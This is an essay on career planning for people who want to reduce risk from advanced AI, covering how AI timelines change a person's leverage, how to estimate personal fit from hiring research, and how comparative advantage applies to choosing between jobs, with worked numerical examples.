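For work against takeover, Forethought recommends planning for timelines of two to ten years. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once should probably aim at the early end. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that such people could cut risk by 30–50% more on short timelines, which would be enough to offset the lower value of the future in those scenarios. But they don't estimate the risk reduction itself, so their numbers show only that a difference of this size would be enough, not that such people could achieve it.

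Funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035. If AI automates AI research by 2027, nobody will have time to start enough organisations and train enough staff to use tens of billions of dollars well. A later and slower takeoff might also leave a long period in which people can still control human-level AIs, and funders could pay for thousands of them to do research without recruiting anyone.

This limit applies to very large sums. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd said METR had described about 30 excellent projects to him but had staff for only one or two in the next quarter. He thinks more money would help METR hire people and buy computing power. If the lawyer stays in private practice and donates part of her salary, she can reasonably do so now.

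Forethought also argues that people concerned about AI will have more resources if they have more time. The effective altruism community, from which much of the AI safety field came, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. A funder can benefit directly by investing, although savings can disappear. Forethought's growth figure for money leaves out $16.5 billion from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. For somebody choosing a job, a larger community mostly means that one more person adds less. More time raises her leverage only if she uses it to improve her skills or reach a better position.

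According to the note, people who work on the quality of the future should aim at long timelines, such as 2045, mainly because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes late, so their improvements are less likely to be wasted. This effect is modest unless takeover risk is very high. If the risk is 30% in a fast world and 10% in a slow one, the same improvement is worth about 1.29 times as much in the slow world (0.9/0.7).

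An individual's access could easily outweigh that. Forethought notes that people in AI safety now work at the leading companies or alongside them, and that they would have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one. But researchers have studied some of these dangers, such as AI-enabled coups, in depth only in the last few years, and better ideas may come with time. Taylor and MacAskill can't tell which effect is larger in general. Somebody who can already influence an AI company's rules on who may give orders to its models has good reason to start with the short scenario.

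### Students and senior officials

Todd's advice on timing depends heavily on age. In the 80,000 Hours interview he compared a fresh graduate with someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government, and guessed that the official could help "maybe like 10 times, 100 times more". He added that a student just starting college might not have graduated if AGI comes in 2029. He therefore thinks younger people should generally aim at somewhat later scenarios, such as automated AI researchers arriving in the early 2030s. Established people have less room to improve, so they can concentrate on short timelines.

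On Multiplier's weights, work done after 2036 has a ninth of the leverage of work done before 2029. For the same amount of decision importance, a graduate who became ten times as effective by 2037 would barely make up for the lower leverage. If she became a hundred times as effective, she would do about eleven times as much good as she would have before 2029.

The official in Todd's example is also someone who succeeded. If one graduate in five reaches such a post and becomes ten times as effective, while the others stay as effective as they were at the start, the graduates become only 2.8 times as effective on average. Todd says that people who took his advice to work on AI around 2016 now often hold senior posts in nonprofits, research teams and governments. Their careers show that ten years of preparation can work, but they don't show how often it does.

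A person's best year is the one in which the product of her ability and the leverage of AI work is highest. This needn't be the year he picks, when her rising ability crosses the falling leverage. If leverage falls by 20% a year, she must become 25% more effective each year to have the same impact as the year before. A new graduate may manage that for several years, but a lawyer with fifteen years' experience probably can't unless she moves into a job with much more authority.

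Retraining raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Todd argued that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost work in roughly four or five years, so it is worthwhile even for someone who plans only five years ahead. But if the five years include the year of training, the gain is slightly too small, because four years at 1.2 times the usual productivity produce 4.8 years' worth of work, against five without the training. Breaking even takes a gain of 25%, or more if the first year has extra leverage. Todd thinks many people can gain more than 20%.

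Unlike most forecasters, he measures the time available by how long a person has until the years in which she can do the most good. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that these years may not end when AGI arrives, and that after a slow takeoff there might be useful things to do for another 10 or 15 years. He thinks everybody should plan at least five or ten years ahead, which makes training more attractive than a forecast of AGI by 2029 would suggest.

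### Citizenship, contacts and savings

Citizenship, like age, affects which scenarios a person has leverage in. Many government jobs are open only to citizens, and naturalisation can take years. An American lawyer who wants to influence federal AI policy in 2027 can apply now, but a foreign lawyer with the same skills may have to wait until the 2030s, or work for a government that will probably have more influence over AI later than it has today.

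Contacts matter in a similar way. Someone who knows people at AI companies or in government may get a proposal read within a week. Someone who knows many talented students could recruit some of them, but most will need years before they can do much. Forethought makes the same point about backing candidates for state office, who may later move up to national office. Backing them is more useful if AI comes in 2035 or 2045 than if it comes in 2027.

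Savings determine how quickly a person can change careers. A lawyer with a mortgage and two children may be unable to take a three-month fellowship with no job at the end of it, however valuable work in the next two years would be. Other people are limited by the kind of work they do best. Treaties and new research fields develop through steps that must happen in sequence, so extra staff can't speed them up much. If the lawyer is best at negotiating international agreements, doing that work probably means relying on longer AI timelines.

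Two people with the same beliefs may therefore be right to specialise in different timelines. Staff at leading AI companies and officials in important government posts should usually put more weight on the next few years, and people still at school should put more on later ones.

### The lawyer inside and outside a regulator

Suppose the lawyer already advises a regulator and is working on rules that would require AI companies to keep their systems under human control. She can cut the risk of a takeover by 0.002 percentage points if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, but by only 0.001 points if that happens by the end of 2035, because many more people will be working on such rules by then.

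Suppose instead that she works in private practice and would need three years to reach the same post. In the 2027 scenario she could only respond to public consultations and write articles, which would cut the risk by 0.0002 percentage points. In the 2035 scenario she would still have about six years in the post, enough to cut the risk by 0.0008 points. All four figures are invented. The table gives them in thousandths of a percentage point and multiplies them by the two estimates of the value of the future.

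| | Automation by end of 2027 | Automation by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Already advises the regulator: cut in risk | 2 | 1 |
| Multiplied by Taylor's value | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Multiplied by MacAskill's value | 0.088 | 0.068 |
| Needs three years: cut in risk | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Multiplied by Taylor's value | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Multiplied by MacAskill's value | 0.009 | 0.054 |

With the same assumptions about AI, she has more leverage in the 2027 scenario if she already has the post, but five or six times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one if she needs three years to get it.

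If these were the only possible dates and nothing carried over between them, the adviser should prepare for 2027 if she thinks its probability is above a threshold of 39% on Taylor's figures or 44% on MacAskill's. For the lawyer in private practice, the thresholds are 84% and 86%. The choice between Taylor's and MacAskill's figures changes the threshold by a few points, while starting position changes it by more than 40. Greenblatt's general case for short timelines may be right for the adviser but bad advice for the lawyer who is three years away.

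The thresholds would again be 39% and 84% if she worked on preventing coups, assuming takeover risks of 30% and 10% and the same proportions between the improvements she could make.

She may also reach the post too late to use it. Ord's range in *Broad Timelines* implies about a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years of early 2026. Greenblatt's forecast makes the wait look riskier, though a regulator would still have decisions to make after AI research is automated.

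Before she settles on a scenario, the lawyer should find out whether she really needs three years. Todd told 80,000 Hours that people can move into policy and government roles in a couple of months, and on The Cognitive Revolution he said the move often takes a year. Neither figure is for a senior advisory post, but a junior job might be enough to change the result. If she could get one quickly and use it to cut the risk in the 2027 scenario by 0.0005 points, her threshold on Taylor's figures would fall from 84% to 67%.

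## Estimating personal fit

Getting a post early helps the lawyer only if she is good at the work, so 80,000 Hours' formula multiplies the average impact of a job by her personal fit for it. The formula also multiplies career capital by fit, because somebody in the wrong job gets less done now and gains fewer skills and contacts. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a person expects to be average in job A and in the top 30% in job B. If the top 30% produce twice as much as the average, B is the better choice unless the average person in A does more than twice as much good as the average person in B.

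The multiplication is easy, but few people can know that they will be in the top 30% at a job they haven't done.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats fit and average impact as independent, which implies, often wrongly, that somebody twice as productive does twice as much good in any job and any scenario. A regulator that needs one sound rule on incident reporting gains little from a lawyer who could draft two. A careless security engineer may leave a way in for attackers, and no positive multiplier can represent that harm.

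Fit can also change with the scenario. Two years of retraining might give the lawyer a fit of 1 for alignment research if AI progresses slowly, but close to zero if AI takes over that research before she finishes. She should therefore estimate her fit separately for each scenario.

Both factors also have to refer to the same group of people. Suppose researchers on a safety team do 10 units of good a year on average, while the average applicant would do 3. If the lawyer would do as well as the average applicant, her fit relative to the team is 0.3 and her impact is 3. But if she takes the job's impact from the team and measures her fit against the applicants, she gets a fit of 1 and an impact of 10, more than three times the correct figure. This is an easy mistake because people hear about a job's impact from those who have the job, but mostly meet others who want it.

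### How much people differ in the same job

The classic estimates for ordinary jobs come from a meta-analysis by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*. The standard deviation of employees' output, as a percentage of the average, was about 19% in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs, with larger values for sales. Law is in the high-complexity group, so a lawyer one standard deviation above the mean produces roughly 1.5 times as much as the average lawyer.

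*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) argued that psychologists had underestimated the best performers by assuming that performance follows a bell curve. The paper examined 198 samples containing 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Its first study covered 490,185 researchers in 54 fields and counted the articles each had published in their field's top five journals between January 2000 and June 2009. In all 54 fields, a power law, which allows far more extreme values, fitted the counts better than a bell curve, with an average misfit of about 24,000 compared with 44 trillion.

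Those huge numbers measure how badly a curve fits, so they don't show how far ahead the best researchers are. The sample also includes only people with at least one article in a top journal. Because it leaves out everyone who tried and failed, a bell curve was unlikely to fit.

*On the Distribution of Job Performance*, a reply to O'Boyle and Aguinis, attributes their extreme results to their choice of measures. It argues that a performance measure should reflect what people do and combine many instances of it. A count of articles in five journals also depends on editors, co-authors and funding. The tails are much thinner for some other measures, such as the average length of a call-centre worker's calls or a basketball player's points per minute.

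The older work is limited too. Hunter and colleagues found that output in highly complex jobs doesn't seem to follow a bell curve, so their 48% figure can't show how far ahead the very best lawyers or doctors are.

In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd (2021) compared many measures of performance, mostly by fitting a curve to each. They have little confidence in the curves' exact shapes, but the differences between types of work are large.

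| Work | Measure | Share of the total from the top 1% | 99th percentile relative to the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-complexity jobs, such as mail carrier | Output | 3.0% | 1.4 times |
| Medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | Output | 3.7% | 1.7 times |
| Physicists with long careers | Papers written | 4.0% | 3.8 times |
| Physicists with long careers | Citations | 7.2% | 7.5 times |
| More-cited authors in *Nature* | Citations, split among co-authors | 26% | 16 times |

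Outcomes vary even more among startups. The top 1% of companies funded by the investor Y Combinator account for more than 80% of the total value. Someone founding an AI safety organisation may face a similar spread of outcomes, though nobody has measured it.

80,000 Hours also cites a study of leaders in several fields, in which the most productive person contributed about 100 times as much as the least productive. This ratio doesn't help much in choosing a job, because it compares the two extremes, while fit compares one person with the average.

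### How much of the difference is predictable

These figures all come from people who have already done the work, some of whom were lucky. In 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd called differences in performance important but "often oversold". Someone choosing a career needs to know how much of those differences she could have predicted.

Daniel and Todd took their figures for physicists from a study by Sinatra and colleagues of 2,887 physicists who had published regularly for at least 20 years. Its model multiplies an ability factor, which stays constant through a physicist's career, by a new luck factor for each paper. A physicist at the 99th percentile for career citations had 7.5 times as many as the median, but one at the 99th percentile for ability had only 2.9 times the median ability. Luck explains most of the variation between individual papers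 and largely averages out over a career.

Ability therefore matters a great deal in physics, but measuring it takes a long record. Daniel and Todd think a physicist's citations reveal it after about 15 years. The sample also leaves out everyone who quit, so a newcomer can't use it to estimate how likely she is to have such a career at all.

Performance also varies within one person. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) uses data from the Software Engineering Institute to challenge the common claim that the best programmers are ten times as productive as others. Half the variation in the effort a program took came from differences in skill, and the rest came from each programmer's good and bad days. The best and worst performers were seldom the same people each time, so one impressive weekend project is weak evidence of personal fit.

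Some differences between people show early. Daniel and Todd cite a study of mathematicians in which each extra point scored at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations later. They still think predictable differences are often large in complex work, but they are a little less confident of this after their review.

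For about a century, employers have studied how to predict job performance. They usually report the correlation between candidates' test scores and their later performance, where 0 means the scores don't help predict performance and 1 means they predict it perfectly. For decades, most people relied on a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that most of the correlations in that summary were too high.

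| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview, with planned questions and scoring | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample, a short graded piece of the job | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The revision concerns how researchers correct for applicants who were not hired, whose job performance they cannot observe. If an employer hired only the top half of scorers on a test, the scores of those hired span a narrower range, which weakens the correlation between scores and job performance. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards, in this case by 67%.

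But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom their employers had usually chosen by some other method. Sackett and colleagues calculated that such employees' scores are nearly as spread out as applicants' scores, so the right adjustment is usually less than 10%. Earlier reviews had applied the large adjustment to all the studies.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that this argument is conceptual and needs evidence. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* points out that most of the new values are basically the old ones without correction. Sackett's team replied, in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, that they favour correcting when the necessary information exists, but that studies often don't report how the employer chose its staff. If the critics are right, the true values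 may lie between the two columns.

The correlations also vary a lot between workplaces. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate that the correlation for structured interviews is below 0.18 in about one setting in ten. They also report a newer estimate of 0.23 for mental ability tests. Combining methods raises the correlation, which averaged 0.47 across all the combinations they tried of up to five methods.

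### Why a tenfold spread gives a multiplier of about two

Suppose an alignment researcher at the 99th percentile produces ten times as much as the median researcher. A candidate who scores better than 99% of applicants on a work test shouldn't assume she will be that productive, because the test predicts performance only weakly.

Assume that the logarithm of output follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let *r* be the correlation between test scores and log output, and *z* her score in standard deviations above the mean. Her expected output, relative to the average applicant, is

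$$e^{\,r\sigma z-\frac{1}{2}r^2\sigma^2}$$

The 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so a tenfold gap between that percentile and the median makes σ about 0.99. With a perfect test, where *r* is 1, her multiplier would be 6.1 rather than ten, because it compares her with the average, which a few very productive people pull well above the median. With the 2022 value for work samples, 0.33, the multiplier is 2.0, and with the 1998 value, 0.54, it is 3.0. The dispute over the correction therefore changes the answer much less than moving from observed to predicted performance does.

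Her fit is lower still, because she has to compare herself with the people likely to take the job. If the employer hires the top tenth of applicants on the same test, the average person hired should produce about 1.7 times as much as the average applicant. Her fit relative to the people hired is then about 1.2.

The advantage in 80,000 Hours' top-30% example shrinks in the same way. With this spread, people who turn out to be in the top 30% produce 2.3 times the average, but those who score in the top 30% on the work test should expect to produce only 1.4 times.

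Estimates based on low scores also move towards the average. An applicant who does worse than 90% of the others on the work test has an expected multiplier of 0.62, so one poor result wouldn't justify the fit of 0.2 that the lawyer assumed for alignment research. Having no background in programming or mathematics might justify it, because the studies cover people who had at least some reason to apply.

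Her fit of 2 for regulation needs support too. Fifteen years in the job alone are weak evidence, given the correlation of 0.07 for years of experience. Her achievements in those years should be better evidence, since systematic scoring of candidates' past experience and traits has a correlation of 0.38.

### Finding out cheaply

People can't predict their performance well by thinking harder, so 80,000 Hours recommends treating career options as hypotheses. The first step in its *How to find the right career for you* is to rank the options by fit, however uncertain the ranking feels. A lawyer might put a post at a regulator first, a policy institute second and alignment research third.

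Next she lists the uncertainties that could change this order. She may not know whether a regulator would let her draft rules, or whether she could stand spending weeks on experiments that fail. 80,000 Hours suggests asking what the work is like hour to hour, what drives success in the field, and how her record compares with others' at the same stage. For example, if half of a graduate class goes into academia, a student in the top quarter of the class could expect to be in roughly the top half of academics. Her actual rank might be a little lower, since some of her past success was probably luck.

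Some of her success may also be due to her firm. 80,000 Hours cites a study of star investment analysts who tended to fall in the industry rankings after moving to a competitor. The lawyer should ask how much of her work depends on colleagues and clients who wouldn't come with her.

Then she tests her answers, starting with the quickest tests and reconsidering the ranking after each one. The steps and times below come from 80,000 Hours, with examples added for the lawyer.

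| Step | Time | For the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Read about the job and ask a language model about it | 2–5 hours | Read career reviews of AI policy and alignment research |
| Talk to somebody in the field | 2 hours | Ask a regulator's lawyer to describe last week's work |
| Ask a friend for an outside view | 2 hours | Ask a former colleague which option suits her |
| Talk to three more people and read one or two books | 20 hours | Include someone who has hired researchers |
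| Do a short project or apply for jobs | 1–4 weeks | Reproduce a small safety experiment, or draft a model rule |
| Take a placement, internship or course | 2–24 months | Join a regulator on secondment |

The first four steps take less than 30 hours. Even with four weeks of full-time project work, she would spend under 5% of the time two years of retraining takes. Many people skip straight to the last step. 80,000 Hours often meets people who apply for a master's degree to try out economics, when they could have read a textbook first.

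In their research on hiring, Sackett and colleagues find that tests built around a specific job tend to predict job performance better than general measures of ability or personality, so she should learn more from a project built on a real task than from a career quiz. Before starting, she should decide what result would change her ranking, and ask somebody with hiring experience to grade her work alongside other people's. Because any single judge is unreliable, 80,000 Hours recommends averaging at least five predictions.

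Someone testing her fit for a role can stop when her best guess stops changing, or when she has used up the time she set aside. She may still be very unsure, but more tests of the same kind probably won't help. A job she can easily leave deserves less investigation than a long degree.

### Interest, learning and urgency

80,000 Hours calls the match between a person's interests and an occupation one of the worst predictors of performance, with a correlation of 0.24, though people often assume they are suited to whatever interests them. That seems a little harsh, since the newest estimate for mental ability tests is about the same. But the correlation varies so much between settings that it is probably zero or negative in some of them. It also concerns interest in the work itself, and a lawyer may care deeply about misaligned AI but hate debugging code.

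Interest matters for persistence. 80,000 Hours almost never encourages people to enter a career they dislike, because success usually takes years and they are unlikely to stay that long. The lawyer can use her interest to judge how long she would last in a job, and her test results to judge how good she would be at it. She could easily inflate her private sense of fit for work she already likes, because nobody else can check it, but it would be harder to inflate a grade that someone else gave her.

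Others make the opposite mistake of treating fit as fixed. 80,000 Hours thinks that people build most of their abilities, and suggests they ask what they could become good at. Oprah Winfrey lost an early job as a news anchor after being told she was unfit for television. The most predictive scores are also among the easiest to improve, since people can study for a knowledge test or practise a work task. A low first score in alignment research may show only that the lawyer hasn't learned the subject yet.

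Fit is relative to other people, who are learning too. A 2014 meta-analysis cited by 80,000 Hours found that deliberate practice explained about 20% of the differences in performance in fields such as chess, music and sport, but only 1% in the professions. Researchers dispute the exact size of this effect. The finding suggests that hard work alone won't reliably take someone to the top. It doesn't show that practice is useless, because people in the same profession have all had a lot of it.

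The lawyer could measure how fast she learns by attempting a small research task, studying for a month and then attempting a similar one. According to 80,000 Hours, how fast someone improves compared with people of similar experience is a better guide to long-term success than how well they perform now. She then has to judge whether she would become good enough before the scenario she is preparing for arrives.

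In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, published on Cold Takes in early 2023, Coefficient Giving co-founder Holden Karnofsky advised against rushing into an AI job that is a mediocre fit, as urgency tempts people to do. He wrote that people should, if necessary, stay out of AI jobs while they build skills and wait for a great fit. He also warned against seeing oneself as a hero at the most important time in history, and preferred intense but sustainable work.

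80,000 Hours agrees with only part of this. In the May 2026 version of its guide, it says it would never recommend a high-impact job to someone who would be bad at it. When someone has several promising options and can't tell which is best, it usually advises picking the one that suits them most. But it doesn't rule out jobs that are a mediocre fit, or tell people to wait for a great one.

Waiting has also become harder to justify. When Karnofsky wrote, he put the chance of AI that could automate scientific research within about 15 years at "more than 10%". In March 2026, Greenblatt forecast a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years. If the lawyer could work at a fit of 1 now or wait two years for a fit of 2, waiting is better only if she has more than four useful years left, and she would need even more if the early years matter more.

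Karnofsky's warning is still right for jobs where poor work does damage. An inexperienced security lead could expose an AI company's models to theft, and a badly drafted rule could discredit the regulator that issued it. In a well-supervised junior job, the main loss from a mediocre fit is the person's own time. She might reasonably take such a job on a six-month contract to find out whether her fit is really mediocre.

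## When comparative advantage should change the choice

An estimate of personal fit doesn't account for what the other candidates will do if they don't get the job. Suppose the lawyer joins a regulator, and the runner-up, who is almost as good, advises a parliamentary committee instead. By taking the post, she has also freed him to do that work. If he leaves AI and returns to tax law, she has added only the small difference between how well each of them would do the job.

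A person's *comparative advantage* is the job she should take after accounting for where everyone else would be most useful. The idea comes from trade theory, where it works without anyone having to think about it, but applying it to careers takes a lot of information that people usually don't have.

### Cloth, wine and prices

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the economist David Ricardo imagined England and Portugal trading cloth for wine. He gave the number of men needed to make a certain amount, or "lot", of each in a year.

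| | One lot of cloth | One lot of wine |
|---|---|---|
| England | 100 men | 120 men |
| Portugal | 90 men | 80 men |

Portugal has a reason to buy English cloth even though it needs fewer men to make both goods, because men who are making cloth can't make wine at the same time. The *opportunity cost* of one lot of wine is the cloth the same men could have made instead. In England that is 120/100, or 1.2 lots of cloth, and in Portugal it is 80/90, or about 0.89. To make one lot of cloth, England gives up 0.83 lots of wine and Portugal gives up 1.13. Portugal therefore gives up less to make wine, and England gives up less to make cloth.

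If England and Portugal each want one lot of cloth and one lot of wine, and each makes both itself, England needs 220 men and Portugal 170. If England makes two lots of cloth, Portugal makes two lots of wine, and they swap one for one, England needs only 200 men and Portugal 160, and both consume as much as before.

Ricardo didn't do this last calculation, and he may not have had it in mind. Morales Meoqui (2023) argues that economists have misread the example since the mid-nineteenth century, and that its only purpose was to show that labour doesn't determine the relative value of goods from different countries. He points out that the four numbers give the labour for the total amounts traded, whereas textbooks long treated them as labour per unit. The calculation here uses the traded amounts, so it doesn't depend on that mistake, but it assumes that twice as many men make twice as much.

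The same reasoning applies to people. In a footnote to *On Foreign Trade*, Ricardo describes two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by 20% in hats and by a third in shoes. Ricardo concludes that both men gain if the better one makes only shoes and the other makes only hats. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* explains that someone slower at both tasks can still have the lower opportunity cost in one of them.

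In trade, nobody has to work out these costs, because prices reflect them. Ricardo supposes that a pipe of wine (a large barrel) sells for £50 in England and £45 in Portugal, and a quantity of cloth sells for £45 in England and £50 in Portugal. One merchant makes £5 by shipping the cloth to Portugal, and another makes £5 by shipping the wine to England. Each needs to know only the prices of what he trades. If the English found a cheaper way to make wine and the price in England fell to £45, merchants would stop importing it.

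Wages play a similar role in ordinary jobs. According to Autor's lecture slides *Comparative Advantage* (2026), the first formal account of workers sorting themselves this way was a 1951 paper by Roy. In Roy's model, workers choose between hunting and fishing. A worker who wants to earn the most can compare what he would earn at each, without knowing who else hunts.

The lawyer can't choose a job by its salary, because her pay doesn't measure how much she reduces the risk from AI. A company that wants to avoid regulation might offer her several times a regulator's salary. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* describes a proposal to put a price on impact, in which people who had already done some good would sell *certificates of impact* to donors at auction. If such a market worked well, the lawyer could take the job that paid most, but nobody runs one on a large scale.

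Exchange is less of a problem. England needs to receive wine for its cloth, but two people who both want to prevent an AI takeover don't need to pay each other, because each benefits from the other's work. Each does need to find out what the other can and will do.

### Carlie and Dave

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* describes two people choosing between research and outreach, using numbers that represent units of impact.

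| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both of them, both should do it, for a total of 11. Each can ignore the other's choice and take the job that is their *single-player advantage*, the one in which they would do the most good if nobody else reacted to their choice. This is roughly the job with the highest product of impact and personal fit.

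Now suppose there is one useful place in each role, and a second person in either adds nothing. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, they produce 7 + 1 = 8. If they swap, they produce 2 + 4 = 6. So Dave should do research, although he is worse at it than Carlie and would do four times as much good in outreach. Moving him from outreach to research loses only 3 units, while moving Carlie loses 5.

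With one place in each role and impacts that simply add up, the choice depends on the total each person gives up. Ricardo's rule uses a ratio instead. Carlie gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research and Dave gives up 4, so by that rule Carlie has the comparative advantage in research. The ratio would matter if they could divide their time and trade what they produced.

The ratio matters again if research and outreach multiply each other's value, as they might if outreach is worthless without research to publicise. Putting Dave in research would then produce 1 × 7 = 7, and putting Carlie in research would produce 2 × 4 = 8, so Carlie should do research and Dave should do outreach. 80,000 Hours gets the opposite result in an appendix only because it gives Dave 3 units in outreach there instead of 4.

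80,000 Hours also suggests considering *relative fit*, how good someone would be at a job compared with other members of their community. This is easier to estimate than the best allocation of everybody, but it can mislead. Dave is 50% as productive as Carlie in research and 57% as productive in outreach, so his relative fit favours outreach. That is the wrong job for him if total impact is the sum of each person's impact. When there are only a few people and posts, listing every possible arrangement and comparing the totals is safer.

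This assumes that Dave will cooperate. If he will do outreach regardless of what Carlie does, 80,000 Hours says that she should do research, because she would add 2 units there and nothing in outreach. But this is right only if Dave already has the outreach job. If the employer is still hiring and prefers Carlie, she can take the job and produce 7 units even if Dave then does nothing, compared with a total of 6 if she does research and he does outreach.

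### When other people's choices matter

80,000 Hours gives three conditions that make comparative advantage more likely to change a decision. One is that each extra person in a role adds less than the last, or that different roles depend on each other. Its example of roles that depend on each other uses new numbers for 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave. A Carlie can produce 3 units in direct work or earn $4 to donate, a Dave can produce 1 unit or earn $2, and each direct worker costs $2. The Daves should be the donors, although they earn half as much, because their $60 pays for all 30 Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earned money instead, their $80 would pay for the other 40 people, who would produce only 60 units.

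80,000 Hours isn't sure how much diminishing returns matter in a large group. If a government already has 99 AI policy analysts, the 100th is probably worth almost as much as the 99th. Someone choosing between two large professions can therefore mostly ignore who else will move into them. A general shortage of policy staff still matters, but the leverage of policy jobs already includes it, so treating it as a comparative advantage too would count it twice.

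Other people also have to respond. They need to hear which jobs are vacant or badly filled, be willing to move, and roughly agree about what is valuable. That agreement may be hard to reach in AI safety. An alignment researcher who expects fast timelines won't necessarily fill a gap in a ten-year policy programme, even if someone explains the gap clearly.

The remaining condition is that people's skills don't match the skills the work needs. If jobs are split evenly between research and operations, and half the people suit each, everyone can take the job that suits them best. But if 70% of the people suit research, some of them should probably move to operations. The people to move are those who would lose least by moving, and they may be very good researchers.

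### One research post and one policy post

Nadia has a doctorate in machine learning and has worked for a parliamentary committee. Omar is a machine learning researcher who has never worked in policy. There is one post in alignment research and one in AI policy. These are invented estimates of what each person would produce in each post.

| | Alignment research | AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 6 | 5 |
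| Omar | 4 | 1 |

Nadia is better than Omar at both research and policy, and her own impact is greater in research. If she takes research and Omar takes policy, they produce 7 units of impact in total. If they swap, they produce 9, because she produces one unit less and he produces three more.

This choice is less fragile than Dave's. Policy is also right for Nadia on Ricardo's measure, and it would still be right if the two jobs multiplied each other's value. But she does need somebody to do the research. Let *q* be the probability that Omar takes whichever post she leaves, and suppose that otherwise it stays empty. Nadia should choose policy if 5 + 4*q* is more than 6 + *q*, which means that *q* must be above one third. For any two people and two posts like these, where the other person would do more good in the post she is thinking of leaving, the condition is

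$$q > \frac{\text{what she gives up by switching}}{\text{what the other person gains by switching}}$$

Dave gives up 3 units so that Carlie can gain 5, so he should move to research only if he is more than 60% confident that she will take the outreach job.

People who are good at several things will meet this condition most often, because they give up little by switching. The lawyer isn't one of them, since in the invented example she was worth 1.52 in regulation and only 0.51 in alignment research. A typical entrant was worth 0.76 in regulation and 2.55 in research. If a typical entrant takes whichever job she leaves, the total is 4.07 when she stays in law and 1.27 when she retrains, so counting the other person strengthens her case for law. Retraining would be better only if her replacement in law were worth over 1.01 units more in that job than her replacement in research would be worth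 in theirs.

### What to ask hiring managers

Nadia can estimate her own row of the table, but she probably doesn't know about Omar. 80,000 Hours suggests asking hiring managers how much she would achieve in the job, how much the other candidates would achieve, and what those candidates would do if they weren't hired.

The answers to the first two questions give Nadia a rough rule that she should take the job where she is furthest ahead of the next-best candidate. She is two units ahead of Omar in research and four ahead in policy, so the rule correctly points to policy. Suppose that a third candidate, Priya, would produce 4.5 units in the policy job and has no research experience. Nadia's lead in policy falls to half a unit, and she should take the research post. But if Priya could produce 3 units at another organisation instead, Nadia should still take the policy job.

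| | Total if Nadia takes research | Total if Nadia takes policy |
|---|---|---|
| Only Omar applies as well | 6 + 1 = 7 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Priya also applies and has no useful alternative | 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Priya could produce 3 elsewhere | 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 | 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 |

Omar produces nothing if he gets neither post. Priya's case shows why Nadia has to ask about the other candidates' alternatives. People often turn down a job because somebody else would do it nearly as well. As 80,000 Hours points out, they forget that taking the job frees the other person for other work. That work may be quite valuable if the other person shares their aims.

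A manager may find it hard to put a number on a candidate, so 80,000 Hours suggests asking what annual donation the organisation would value as much as the candidate's work. If a policy institute would value Nadia's work at $300,000 a year and the runner-up's at $100,000, hiring her instead is worth about $200,000 a year to the institute. She can ask the research organisation the same question, then adjust the answers if one organisation does more good with its money.

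Managers can answer without naming anyone, for example by saying that Nadia is far ahead of the rest, or that the second candidate is nearly as good and has another offer. They often won't know what the other candidates would do if they weren't hired, but they can ask on the application form. If both organisations want Nadia, their managers could talk to each other with her permission, which might settle the matter quickly. She should tell both managers that she would be happy to see a better candidate hired, and ask them her questions before accepting the first offer.

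Nadia shouldn't treat the answers as exact, since the real gaps between candidates are probably smaller than their test scores suggest. Managers also have posts to fill, though 80,000 Hours says they already consider the effect on other organisations to some degree, because they don't want to hire someone who could do far more good elsewhere. But *Reforming talent acquisition processes within EA*, a February 2026 forum post by a disappointed job seeker, describes hiring in the effective altruism movement as not much better than hiring anywhere else. That is one person's experience, but it is a reason for Nadia not to assume somebody will fill the post she leaves.

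Comparative advantage is easiest to work out when the people know each other. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and a colleague called Matt were both deciding whether to run it or earn money to fund it. They compared themselves and decided that Todd would be the better chief executive and Matt would earn more. Todd took the job, though he thinks earning money may have been his single-player advantage.

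The comparison soon becomes unmanageable with more people. If Nadia takes one job, one stranger may take the other, and if she switches, a different stranger may replace her. A commenter on *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade* doubts that comparative advantage offers more than extremely weak career advice when there are more than two goods to choose between. That seems right for someone deciding at 18 which field to enter. But Nadia has two possible offers and a few rivals, so she can still learn something useful from the comparison.

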